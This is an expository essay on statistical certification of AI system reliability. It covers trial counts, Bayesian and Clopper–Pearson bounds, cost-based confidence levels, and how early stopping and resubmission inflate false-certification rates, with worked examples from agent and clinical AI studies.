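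To calculate availability, the evaluator first finds the largest number of errors, e*, that the test allows in n cases, then calculates the chance that a system with the true error rate makes no more than e* errors. Both steps need only the binomial distribution, so the evaluator can do them before collecting any data. In simulations of 432 settings, the predicted chance of certification differed from the simulated chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average.

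Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the system is right on 95% of the cases it answers. It then needs 179 cases to have an 80% chance of being certified at 95% confidence, and it passes if it makes no more than 11 errors.

Suppose a regulator wants separate certificates for several groups, such as different tools or kinds of patient, and allows a 5% chance that any of them is wrong. Priye and colleagues divide the 5% equally among the groups, so with 50 groups each test must meet 99.9% confidence. The number of cases per group rises from 179 for a single certificate covering everyone to 287 for 5 groups, 450 for 50 and 600 for 500. The total rises much faster, to 22,500 cases for 50 groups.

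If the system is right on only 91% of cases, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases instead of 450. Reducing the margin from five points to one increases the number of cases needed per group far more than adding hundreds of groups does, because adding groups raises the required confidence but does not change the margin.

Priye and colleagues saw the same pattern with a real language model, the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B, which got 83% of its tool calls right overall. The certificates covered all its calls at a threshold of 0.70, 79% at 0.80, and only 17% at 0.90. When each of four categories of call needed its own certificate at 0.90, coverage fell to 9%. These figures come from one model making single calls, and an agent making long chains of calls could behave quite differently.

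All such planning requires a value for θ, which the test is meant to determine. In simulations, Priye and colleagues looked for the grouping that would let certificates cover the most cases. Given the true error rates, their planner covered 15.7 percentage points more than a simple grouping into equal-sized units. Given error rates estimated from a limited sample, it gained only half a point, partly because it favours groupings that look better in the sample than they are. Using one half of the planning data to propose groupings and the other half to choose among them recovered some of the gain.

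An evaluator with a single system faces a milder version of this problem. If a pilot study comes out well, θ is probably somewhat lower than the pilot estimate, and a test sized from that estimate will then be too small.

One remedy is to average the power over a range of plausible values of θ, which statisticians call assurance. If θ is equally likely to be 0.97 or 0.99, a test of 100 trials with a threshold of 0.95 has an assurance of (19% + 74%)/2, or about 47%. The distribution used for this average needn't be the prior used in the certificate. Too much optimism in planning wastes a test at worst, but in the certificate's prior it can lead to a bad system being approved.

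The number of usable trials can be uncertain too. *Available Guardrails* gives the example of a system that never makes an error and answers half of all cases. Certifying it requires 29 answered cases. Out of 58 cases it answers 29 on average, but about 45% of the time it answers fewer and can't be certified. An evaluator who plans only the minimum number of trials can also fall short if a server fault loses a few runs.

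### Failures too rare to test for

Some requirements are too strict to demonstrate in practice with any of these formulas. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the limit for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. The limit officially excluded software faults, but they think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers measure other risks numerically. They also don't think the limit is absurd, since it amounts to about a 10% chance that one of the many critical systems on board will cause at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

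It is hard to show that a system meets this requirement. At 95% confidence, a failure-free test would have to last 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years. The fleet in the example would fly roughly 10⁸ hours in its working life. Even if every aircraft retired without a failure, the fleet would have flown only a thirtieth of the hours needed to support the claim on which it was approved to fly.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider whether debugging offers a faster route. Engineers test a program, fix the fault behind each failure and keep testing, and a statistical model estimates the reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. That estimate grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

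They explain that returns diminish because a program starts with many faults, each causing failures at its own rate, and testing tends to find the frequent ones first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix might also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule that out is to run the program for a long time without a failure. A better statistical model wouldn't help, because a record of failures can reveal little about events that hardly ever happen.

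If the prior is uniform and all n trials pass, the Beta posterior gives a probability of exactly one half that the next n + 1 trials will all pass. Testing therefore supports strong predictions only about runs of trials much shorter than the test itself.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject two opposite conclusions that people have drawn from this argument. Some engineers concluded that, since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to certify aircraft software by its development process without asking for a demonstration. Others wanted to give up probabilities for design faults and rely on better engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini argue that choosing between two sets of practices still involves probabilities, because it means asking which is more likely to produce a system that seldom fails. They count it as a benefit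 of the method if the calculation shows only limited grounds for confidence before a system goes into use, because society can then decide openly whether to accept the risk, perhaps with a less strict requirement for the early years.

They also point out that their earlier paper set no numerical limit on what testing can support, though other writers often cite it as proof that testing can't support failure probabilities below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The feasible limit depends on the claim, the confidence required and the budget, and fast computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. But when the number of trials is no longer the obstacle, the evaluator has to worry more about whether the simulation and the automatic marking are correct.

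IEC 61508 defines the SILs, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at SIL 4, but elsewhere recognizes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Much more modest targets can also require many trials. For a program that fails on one input in ten thousand, an evaluator needs about 6,900 random inputs for an even chance of seeing at least one failure, and 30,000 for a 95% chance. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reduces the sampling by analysing the program's code where that is feasible and using random tests to estimate the failure rate in the rest of the input space. This is especially useful when rare failures cluster in a few regions. But it requires code that someone can reason about, which rules out most of what a neural network does.

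### Long and costly trials

Each trial costs more when the system is an AI agent. Suppose one attempt at a task takes four hours and $20 of computing. The 58 trials of a failure-free test at a threshold of 95% would cost $1,160. The 2,400 trials needed for a system with a true success rate of 82% against a threshold of 80% would cost $48,000 and run for 9,600 hours. Running many copies of the agent at once would reduce the waiting time but not the computing cost. If an expert has to mark each result, the marking may cost more than the computing.

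Current evaluations are much smaller. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, running each task five times under standard conditions. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 other τ-bench tasks in which earlier work had found errors. Each model therefore had 130 standard runs on τ-bench. Repeats of the same task don't count as independent trials, but even if all 130 runs did, a model could fail at most two and still be certified at a threshold of 0.95.

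Automatic marking makes larger tests possible. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment. A program compared the final state of the database with the correct one, so nobody had to read the 10,140 results. But 20 runs are still few for a claim about any single task. If an agent completes a task in all 20 runs, there is a 95% probability that its success probability on that task is above 0.867.

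When the number of trials is fixed, an evaluator can instead calculate the highest threshold that they could certify from those trials. After n straight passes, this threshold is (1 − δ) raised to the power 1/(n + 1). The last column gives the success probability that a system needs for an 80% chance of passing all n trials.

| Trials, all passed | Highest threshold at δ = 0.90 | Highest threshold at δ = 0.95 | θ needed for an 80% chance of a perfect record |
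|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.681 | 0.607 | 0.956 |
| 10 | 0.811 | 0.762 | 0.978 |
| 20 | 0.896 | 0.867 | 0.989 |
| 50 | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.971 | 0.998 |

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which is enough to support a claim of at most about 60% reliability. An agent would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to have a good chance of being certified at even that level.

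## What the required probability means and how to set it

The sample sizes above all depend on δ, the required probability. Most of them use 0.95, a value chosen more from habit than by calculation. To choose δ deliberately, an evaluator has to know what it means, and a certificate issued at 0.95 is easy to misread because three different claims about it sound alike.

### Three claims that sound alike

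Take a test with 100 trials, a threshold of 0.80, a required probability of 0.95 and a uniform prior. The pass mark is 87, and a system passes exactly 87 trials. An evaluator might then say any of the following:

- Given this record, there is at least a 95% probability that this system's θ exceeds 0.80. This is a claim about the clearance probability.
- A system whose θ is 0.80 or lower would earn the certificate at most 5% of the time. This is a claim about the false-certification rate.
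- At least 95% of the systems that hold this certificate have a θ above 0.80. This is a claim about the share of sound certificates.

The clearance probability is 0.957, so the evaluator can make the first claim to anyone who accepts the uniform prior. The false-certification rate is 4.7% for a system at exactly 0.80 and lower for less reliable systems. But the share of certificates that are correct depends on which systems people submit, and the evaluator can't learn that from one system's record. If every submitted system had a θ of 0.80, fewer than one in twenty would be certified, and every certificate would be false.

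Reliability engineers call the danger of accepting a bad product the consumer's risk and the danger of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) distinguishes classical from posterior versions of both. The classical consumer's risk is the probability that a product passes given that it is bad, while the posterior consumer's risk is the probability that it is bad given that it has passed. The paper also considers a stricter alternative, in which every result that counts as a pass must meet the risk limit by itself, as in a Beta rule.

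A test plan can control one of these risks but not another. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) examines tests that destroy the items, so the buyer cares about the quality of the items that remain. It considers ISO 2859-2, an international standard with sampling plans for single batches of goods. For batches of 55 to 500 items, the standard's samples are too small to keep the consumer's risk below 10% when it is calculated with a uniform prior.

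### Deriving δ from costs

Suppose that certifying an unsound system costs C, refusing a sound one costs R, and a correct decision costs nothing. Let P be the clearance probability. Certifying then has an expected cost of C(1 − P), and refusing has an expected cost of RP. Certifying is cheaper when

C(1 − P) < RP, which means P > C / (C + R)

The right-hand side is the required probability. If a false certificate would cost $190,000 and a wrongful refusal $10,000, δ should be 190/200, or 0.95. Only the ratio of the costs matters, and it equals δ/(1 − δ):

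| Required probability | Cost of false certification relative to wrongful refusal |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 |

The observed-rate rule amounts to a δ near one half, which treats the two errors as roughly equally serious. The top rung of the trust ladder for deployment agents has an implied δ of 0.39, which treats a false certificate as the less serious error. On the same reading, HB-Eval's tiers treat a false certificate as 19 times as serious as the other error for both supervised use and production with oversight, and 99 times as serious for autonomous use. It is odd that the first two ratios are equal, since a supervisor who catches mistakes should make a false certificate less serious.

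Both costs depend on what happens next. If a refused system can be resubmitted next week with more trials, R is only the cost of a week's delay and more testing, which favours a high δ. If users would notice an unsound system within a day and withdraw it, C is small as well. Someone still has to estimate C and R, and the estimates may be rough, but setting δ to 0.95 also assumes a ratio between them, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately.

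### When harm grows with the shortfall

The formula assigns the same loss C to a system with reliability 0.799 as to one with reliability 0.40. This is reasonable if the damage comes from falling below 80% at all, for instance because a contract or a law requires that level. Often, though, the damage grows with the number of failures.

A system that passes 13 of 13 trials and one that passes 821 of 1,000 both earn a certificate at a threshold of 0.80 and a required probability of 0.95. Their clearance probabilities are almost equal, at 0.956 and 0.950. But if the first system is in fact below the threshold, it is below by 5.3 percentage points on average, while the second would be below by about half a point. An evaluator who expects harm to rise with the shortfall should therefore be much more worried about the first certificate.

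In the simplest case, the evaluator doesn't need δ. Suppose each successful run is worth $1 and each failed run loses $4. The average value per run is θ − 4(1 − θ), or 5(θ − 0.80), which is positive when θ exceeds 0.80. The expected value is 5 times the gap between the posterior mean and 0.80, so the evaluator should certify whenever the posterior mean is above 0.80. A record of 9 passes in 10 has a posterior mean of 0.833, so it would qualify, even though its clearance probability is only 0.678.

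That argument holds only if gains and losses add up from run to run, a cluster of failures does no extra harm, and the system is easy to withdraw later. These conditions fit a tool that drafts routine emails better than one that controls a landing. For cases in between, the evaluator can write down the loss from certifying at each value of θ, average it over the Beta posterior already in hand, and compare the result with the loss from refusing.

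### How a third of the certificates can be wrong

Now suppose 1,000 systems come in for the test with 100 trials and a pass mark of 87. Of these, 900 have a θ of 0.78 and 100 have a θ of 0.85. The binomial distribution gives the results:

| True success probability | Systems submitted | Chance of reaching 87 passes | Expected certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 900 | 1.6% | 14.4 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 34.7% | 34.7 |

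About 49 systems are certified, and 29% of them are below 0.80. The false-certification rate is well under its 5% limit, and every certified system has a clearance probability of at least 0.95 under the uniform prior. Nothing went wrong with the arithmetic. Bad systems rarely pass, but there are nine times as many of them, and two thirds of the good ones don't pass either. (Doctors meet the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even with an accurate test.)

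The clearance probability was misleading here because the prior did not match the systems. A uniform prior gives an 80% probability that a system is unsound, meaning its reliability is below 0.80. But it spreads that probability evenly down to zero, and most systems in that range would have almost no chance of reaching 87 passes. The actual unsound systems are just below the threshold, which is plausible if developers keep improving a system until it looks ready and then submit it.

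If submissions were spread uniformly, only about 0.6% of the certificates would be false. In general, when the prior matches the distribution of submitted systems, a fraction P of the systems with clearance probability P are sound. Every certified system has a P of at least δ, so at least a fraction δ of the certificates are sound. Without that match, the clearance probability doesn't determine the share of sound certificates.

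With the correct prior for this example, a system that passes 87 trials has a 57% probability of being sound:

- The chance of exactly 87 passes is 10.0% at θ = 0.85 and 0.82% at θ = 0.78, so the record favours 0.85 by about 12 to 1.
- The odds beforehand were 9 to 1 the other way.
- The combined odds are about 12 to 9, or 1.35 to 1.

The pass mark would have to rise to 93 to bring the probability above 0.95, and only about 1 in 80 of the good systems would reach it.

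Setting δ = 0.95 implies that a false certificate is 19 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. By that weighting, the original test does more harm than refusing all 1,000 systems without running a single trial. If each wrongful refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, the test's 14.4 false certificates and 65.3 wrongful refusals total about 339 units, compared with 100 for refusing every system.

A longer test fixes most of this. With 1,000 trials and a pass mark of 821, fewer than 1% of the certificates would be false and nearly all the good systems would pass, for a total cost of about 14. The extra data separate 0.78 from 0.85 so clearly that the mismatched prior hardly matters, though it would still matter for systems at 0.799.

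### The Clopper–Pearson bound

An evaluator who distrusts all priors can control the false-certification rate directly by certifying the system only if the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on θ, at 95% confidence, is at least τ. This bound is the value of θ at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of passes is exactly 5%. At any lower θ, that probability is smaller.

Traditionally, a confidence interval must contain the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever that value is (Agresti and Min, 2001, *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*). The Clopper–Pearson bound meets this requirement for every θ and every number of trials, so any system at or below τ earns a certificate at most 5% of the time.

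As with the CORE-RL test budgets, the Beta rule with a uniform prior needs one trial fewer than the Clopper–Pearson rule. It gives the same verdict on n trials and f failures as Clopper–Pearson does on n + 1 trials and f failures, so the uniform prior in effect adds one pass to every system's record. The Clopper–Pearson bound comes from a prior with pseudo-counts of zero passes and one failure, so its posterior after s passes and f failures is Beta(s, f + 1).

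The extra pass also limits how far the uniform-prior rule can exceed 5%. Imagine a system exactly at τ that has had at most f failures in n trials. With probability τ it passes one more trial, and it then has at most f failures in n + 1. Therefore

P(at most f failures in n + 1) ≥ τ × P(at most f failures in n)

The uniform-prior rule certifies only if the left side is at most 1 − δ, so the false-certification rate is at most (1 − δ)/τ. With δ = 0.95, this bound is 5.3% at a threshold of 0.95 and 6.3% at a threshold of 0.80. The uniform prior therefore nearly provides the frequentist guarantee, although it was not designed to.

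Other priors don't. Here is the shortest failure-free test that each rule accepts when the threshold and the required probability are both 0.95, with the chance that a system at exactly 0.95 would pass it:

| Rule | Straight passes needed | False-certification rate at θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 59 | 4.8% |
| Uniform prior | 58 | 5.1% |
| Wilson bound | 52 | 6.9% |
| Jeffreys prior | 38 | 14% |
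| Beta(27.3, 0.5) prior | 11 | 57% |

The last prior comes from a published reliability study, where it may well have been justified. But a buyer who doesn't share the vendor's optimism would be accepting a test that a system at the threshold passes more than half the time.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals, but that choosing them over approximate ones involves a trade-off. One drawback is that, because passes are whole numbers, the false-certification rate is usually below 5%, and good systems fail certification slightly more often than necessary.

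### The Wilson bound

The Wilson lower bound replaces the exact binomial calculation with a bell curve. It is the value of θ that lies z standard errors below the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at θ. It therefore reaches τ exactly when the observed rate is at least τ + z√(τ(1 − τ)/n), the approximate pass mark used earlier for planning. If no trial fails, the lower bound is n/(n + z²). With z = 1.645 and a threshold of 0.95, it requires at least 52 trials, seven fewer than the exact bound.

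The bell curve is symmetric, but the distribution of passes near 100% is lopsided, with a long tail of bad results and a hard limit at a perfect score. At high thresholds, a system exactly at the threshold therefore meets the Wilson criterion somewhat more than 5% of the time. In a test that allows one failure, the Wilson criterion requires 87 trials and the exact rule requires 93, and using 87 gives a false-certification rate of 6.4%. The Wilson interval still performs well when averaged over many values of θ, and for many purposes the difference is small. But it is poorly suited to a certificate that promises a maximum error rate, particularly since the exact bound takes one line of code.

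### A clinical agent certified in tiers

In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the Wilson bound to decide how much a diagnostic agent may do without a clinician. In the main tests, the agent ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough for a hospital's own computers. In three of the four sets of cases, the agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis. In the fourth, it read records of liver tumours. The same model then scored whether the evidence was sufficient to support a diagnosis, without seeing the one proposed. The half of cases with the highest scores were candidates for automatic acceptance, and clinicians would review the rest.

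The protocol tries up to three tiers, starting with the cheapest:

- a single run per case
- five runs per case, with the most consistent cases accepted on the consensus diagnosis
- full deferral, in which clinicians review every case

Both automatic tiers require a Wilson lower bound of at least 95% on the share of accepted diagnoses that are correct. To test this requirement, Qiu and colleagues randomly split each set of cases 200 times, certified on one part and checked the result on the other.

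| Cases | Target | Single-run tier certified | False certifications | Full deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 551 acute-care cases | 95% | 98% of splits | 0% | 1% |
| 599 cases of abdominal pain | 95% | 17.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 274 cases across specialties | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 181 liver tumours, full records | 95% | 28% | 0% | 72% |

The study counts a certification as false if the observed accuracy of the accepted cases in the test part, rather than θ, fell below the target. Across all the abdominal cases, the single-run tier accepted 300 and got 290 right. Each split puts about half of these in the part used for certification, where the Wilson rule allows three errors in 150 and the exact rule allows two. If three of the ten errors land there, the other seven are in the test part, which scores 143 of 150, or 95.3%, and the certification counts as correct. If only two land there, the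 certification record is stronger, but the other eight errors lower the test score to 94.7% and the certification counts as false.

By this calculation, about 17% of splits should certify the single-run tier and about 5% should then miss the target, close to the reported 17.5% and 3.5%. With a uniform prior, 290 correct diagnoses in 300 give a 0.89 probability that θ exceeds 0.95, so most of those "false" certificates were probably right. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a fixed set makes the two parts negatively correlated and that the 200 splits are not independent. The study is better evidence of how stable the verdicts are than of how often they are wrong.

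The liver cases show that every certificate issued can be false even when the false-certification rate is low. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the records, the share of correct diagnoses among accepted cases fell to 94.5%. A lenient version of the rule, with z = 1.0, corresponds to about 84% confidence and needs only 19 error-free cases. It certified 22.5% of the splits, and all of them missed the target. The strict rule certified only 1.5% of the splits, but these all missed the target too. When a system doesn't meet the requirement, a better rule can only reduce the number of false certificates.

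Trying a second tier on the same cases after the first has failed also gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. The main analysis does not correct for this.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that hospitals set the target and the confidence level from the relative harms of the two errors, though they used 95% for both in their main analysis. To apply the cost formula, a hospital would have to put a value on the harm of wrongful refusal, which here is mostly the time clinicians spend on cases the agent would have got right. The study measured computing costs but not clinicians' time.

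### Certificates for several agents

The exact bound can also certify a group of agents that work together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, consider agents that must each satisfy a contract, meaning a list of conditions on their behaviour, and ask how often all of them do so on the same task. They define three tiers, which differ in the evidence available instead of the level of reliability:

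- If all the agents were scored on the same tasks as a complete system, the evaluator counts the tasks on which every agent passed and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound.
- If the complete system was never run, the evaluator uses how often each agent passed and how often groups of them passed together. The certificate is the lowest joint success probability consistent with those frequencies, after allowing for sampling error.
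- A fitted statistical model of how the agents' failures are related gives a third estimate, which Bhardwaj and colleagues report as a diagnostic but never as a certificate.

Individual pass rates alone may not guarantee that a group of agents ever succeeds. If four agents each pass 75% of tasks, they could each fail a different quarter of the tasks, so that every task has one failing agent and the group never succeeds.

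In one experiment, four agents running the same model attempted 717 tasks, and all four passed 53.3% of them. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.50. The certified value was 0.25 using only individual and pairwise frequencies, and 0.41 after adding the frequencies for groups of three. Not observing the whole system would therefore lower the certified value from about 0.50 to 0.41. The software uses the weaker certificate unless the user states that the complete system was run, because the results table can't show whether it was.

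More trials usually reduce the error from a mismatched prior, but they do not correct a wrong model of the trials. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which three agents all pass together 33% of the time, but a model fitted only to individual and pairwise results estimates 39%. Its nominal 95% lower bound was at or below the true value in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because the bound settled closer to the wrong value as data accumulated.

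(Bhardwaj and colleagues also give a certificate that allows a team to check the results after every task. In simulations of systems at the threshold, it was wrong at most 4.7% of the time against a limit of 5%.)

### Conformal reliability levels

Conformal prediction is another method that needs no prior. It uses marked examples to produce sets of answers that contain a correct answer with a stated frequency. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) turns this into a single score. The system answers each of n questions several times, a person marks the most common answer to each, and the reliability level is the number marked correct divided by n + 1. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

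With s correct and f incorrect answers to n questions, the reliability level is s/(n + 1), the mean of a Beta(s, f + 1) distribution. The 5th percentile of the same distribution is the 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound. For 95 correct answers in 100, the reliability level is 94.1% and the lower bound is about 90%. Averaged over many sets of questions, the reliability level is slightly below the true rate, but on any one set it can easily be above it. If the true rate is 95%, a test with 100 questions gives a level above 95% about 44% of the time. Comparing the level with a threshold is therefore roughly the same as comparing the observed rate with it, and an evaluator can't treat the level as a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

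### Calibrating the required probability

Drug regulators face the same choice between a probability and an error rate. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* as a non-binding draft. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the draft offers three ways to define success. A company can set the required probability so that an ineffective drug rarely succeeds, for instance at most 2.5% of the time. It can also base the criterion directly on the posterior probability of a meaningful benefit, or derive it from benefits, risks and costs.

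For pass/fail trials, full calibration removes the prior's influence on the verdict. With a fixed number of trials, more passes always mean a higher clearance probability, so a Beta rule is equivalent to a pass mark under any prior. The chance that a system at τ reaches the mark depends only on the mark. If evaluators with different priors each set δ to the smallest value that keeps this chance at or below 5%, they all get the same mark, the Clopper–Pearson one. For example, an evaluator with a Jeffreys prior would have to raise δ from 0.95 to about 0.986 for a failure-free test at a threshold of 0.95 to require 59 passes.

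Calibration is reassuring for a regulator, but it means the Bayesian calculation adds little beyond the number printed on the certificate. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, finds the calibration option discouraging for similar reasons and welcomes the guidance's sections on doing without it. A rule built around a system exactly at the threshold ignores any good existing evidence that the real system is unlikely to be near the threshold.

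### A probability or a guarantee

The clearance probability addresses what most people want to know, which is whether this particular system is good enough. It can be used directly in a cost calculation and can include evidence from earlier systems. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the prior, and the vendor and the buyer have different interests in that choice. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* lets the consumer choose the prior for the consumer's risk and the producer choose the prior for the producer's risk, which at least makes each side responsible for its own assumptions.

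A limit on the false-certification rate holds even if vendors submit only systems that are just below the threshold. Nobody has to agree on a prior, and anyone can check the limit by simulation. But it doesn't give the probability that a certified system is sound, and it leaves no way to use good evidence from outside the test.

For a fixed test with a uniform prior, the two approaches differ by a single trial, so the choice between them matters little. After 87 passes in 100 trials, the evaluator can report both a clearance probability of 0.957 and a 4.7% chance that a system with a true pass rate of exactly 0.80 would pass at least 87. The choice matters more when an informative prior shortens the test. If the buyer would not have chosen that prior, the error guarantee is the safer basis for a certificate.

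Only a body that certifies many systems can estimate the share of sound certificates. It could pick some certified systems at random, run several thousand more trials on each, and count how many are really above the threshold. If the share is too low, the body can use the results to see where the unsound systems are concentrated and to build its next prior.

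## Repeated attempts and early stopping

The error rates so far apply to a fixed-length test that the evaluator runs once. Evaluators often check the posterior as trials arrive and stop as soon as the system qualifies. Developers also resubmit a system after a refusal, or test several versions and submit the best one. These practices give a system more chances to pass by luck. Resubmission is a more serious problem than early stopping, because an evaluator who stops early still counts every trial, while a new submission usually leaves out the earlier trials.

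### Three looks at one test

With a uniform prior, a threshold of 0.95 and a required probability of 0.95, a system qualifies after 58 trials with no failures, 92 with one, or 123 with two. Suppose the system's θ is exactly 0.95, so any certificate would be false, and the evaluator checks at those three points and stops as soon as the system qualifies.

1. At trial 58 the system qualifies if it has never failed. The chance is 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%.
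2. To qualify for the first time at trial 92, it needs exactly one failure in the first 58 trials and none in the next 34. (If its only failure came after trial 58, it would already have a certificate.) The failure can fall in any of 58 places, so the chance is 58 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹¹, or 2.7%.
3. To qualify for the first time at trial 123, it needs exactly two failures in the first 92 trials and none in the next 31. There are 4,186 ways to place two failures among 92 trials, but in 561 of them both come after trial 58, and testing would have stopped there. That leaves 3,625 ways, and the chance is 3,625 × 0.05² × 0.95¹²¹, or 1.8%.

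The chance of false certification therefore rises from 5.1% to 7.8% to 9.7%, although each of these tests, run alone at its fixed length, has a chance of only 5.1% or 5.2%.

Checking after every trial gives the same result as these three looks. Between looks, the number of permitted failures doesn't change and the number of actual failures can't fall, so no system can newly qualify. The landing-controller rule, which recalculated after every rollout up to 100, therefore has a 7.8% chance of approving a controller whose reliability is exactly 0.95. Its minimum of 30 rollouts doesn't lower that chance, because no controller could qualify before rollout 58.

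By trial 207 the chance is about 13%, and if testing never ends, the system will certainly qualify eventually. Conventional significance tests have the same weakness. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, reproduce a table showing that testing after each batch of data raises a nominal 5% error rate to 11% with three tests, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. They also cite a survey in which 58% of researchers admitted collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant.

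### Why the posterior ignores the stopping rule

Suppose the system qualifies at trial 123 with two failures. For a given θ, the probability of that outcome is 3,625 θ¹²¹(1 − θ)². If the evaluator had planned 123 trials from the start, the probability of two failures would be 7,503 θ¹²¹(1 − θ)². The stopping rule changes how many sequences can lead to the result, but each sequence still has probability θ¹²¹(1 − θ)². The coefficient cancels when Bayes' rule normalizes the posterior, so the posterior is Beta(122, 3) in both cases.

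Many Bayesians conclude that early stopping is harmless. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that stopping rules are "irrelevant to data interpretation" (quoted in Rouder, 2014, *Optional stopping*). *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) says that a researcher who hides the stopping rule can't fool readers who judge the result by its Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses.

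Rouder tested the claim by simulation. Half the simulated experiments had no effect and half had an effect of known size. Each continued until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until it had 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds in favor of an effect, the ratio of those with an effect to those without was close to those odds, as it was without early stopping.

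The same holds for certificates if the systems' values of θ follow the prior. Among 100,000 systems with θ spread uniformly between 0 and 1, a single look at trial 58 certifies about 1,695, of which 4.8% are unsound. Three looks certify about 2,762, of which 4.9% are unsound.

### Why the error rate still rises

Extra looks nearly double the error rate at θ = 0.95, but the share of unsound certificates hardly changes because good systems also become more likely to qualify. A system at 0.99 has a 56% chance of qualifying with one look and a 90% chance with three. When the systems' reliabilities follow the prior, later certificates are about as sound as the first ones.

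*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) distinguishes three senses in which a Bayesian method can handle early stopping: its result does not depend on the stopping rule, its stated probabilities stay accurate on average over the prior, or its error rate stays within its limit. The Beta rule with a uniform prior meets the first two conditions but not the third.

If a true hypothesis fully specifies the probabilities of the data, the chance of ever finding a Bayes factor of k against it is at most 1/k, however often the researcher looks. Sanborn and Hills show that this guarantee fails when the true hypothesis covers a range of values, as "θ is at most 0.95" does.

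For certification, the limit applies to the average unsound system under the prior. The odds of soundness are 1 to 19 under the uniform prior, and a certificate requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes a Bayes factor of 361. A system drawn at random from the unsound part of the prior therefore has at most a 1 in 361 chance of ever qualifying. But most of those systems are far below the threshold, so this average is a poor guide to the chance for a system at 0.95.

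How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, argue that only someone who would bet according to a prior can rely on Rouder's result. They asked several Bayesians who use the Jeffreys prior whether they would accept a bet it favours, and most said no. The uniform prior has a similar problem, because anyone who believes it should be willing to bet at even odds that the next system submitted will fail more than half its trials.

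In their simulations, de Heide and Grünwald fixed the effect size instead of drawing it from the prior. The posterior odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and much further off with early stopping. Experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence on average.

Something similar happens with certificates if half the submitted systems have a reliability of 0.95 and half have a reliability of 0.99. With a fixed test of 123 trials, 5.6% of the certificates are false. When the results are checked after 58, 92 and 123 trials, the share rises to 9.7%, although the clearance probability on every certificate is still at least 0.95.

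### Resubmission and picking the best version

With 100 trials and the same threshold and required probability, the pass mark is 99, and a system at exactly 0.95 has a 3.7% chance of reaching it. If the developer submits the unchanged system ten times and each attempt starts a new record, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.037)¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

A developer who tests ten different versions, all at 0.95, has the same 31% chance of finding one that qualifies.

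The Bayesian defence of early stopping doesn't apply to resubmission if the posterior leaves out data from earlier attempts. A record of 99 passes in 100 trials gives a clearance probability of 0.964. But if the same system passed 96 of 100 trials on a previous attempt, its complete record is 195 of 200, which gives 0.939 and isn't enough for clearance.

If the evaluator pools all trials of an unchanged system, a resubmission is another look at one growing test. After two attempts, the chance of false certification is 5.3% with pooling and 7.3% without it. The extra looks still add some risk, but earlier failures count in the pooled result. Pooling works only if the evaluator knows about every attempt, including any made with other evaluators.

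A developer with several versions can use one set of trials to choose the best and a fresh set to certify it, so that the choice gives no advantage in the second test. If the same trials must be used for both, the evaluator can divide the permitted error among the versions. With ten versions, the required probability for each is then 0.995, which takes 103 straight passes instead of 58.

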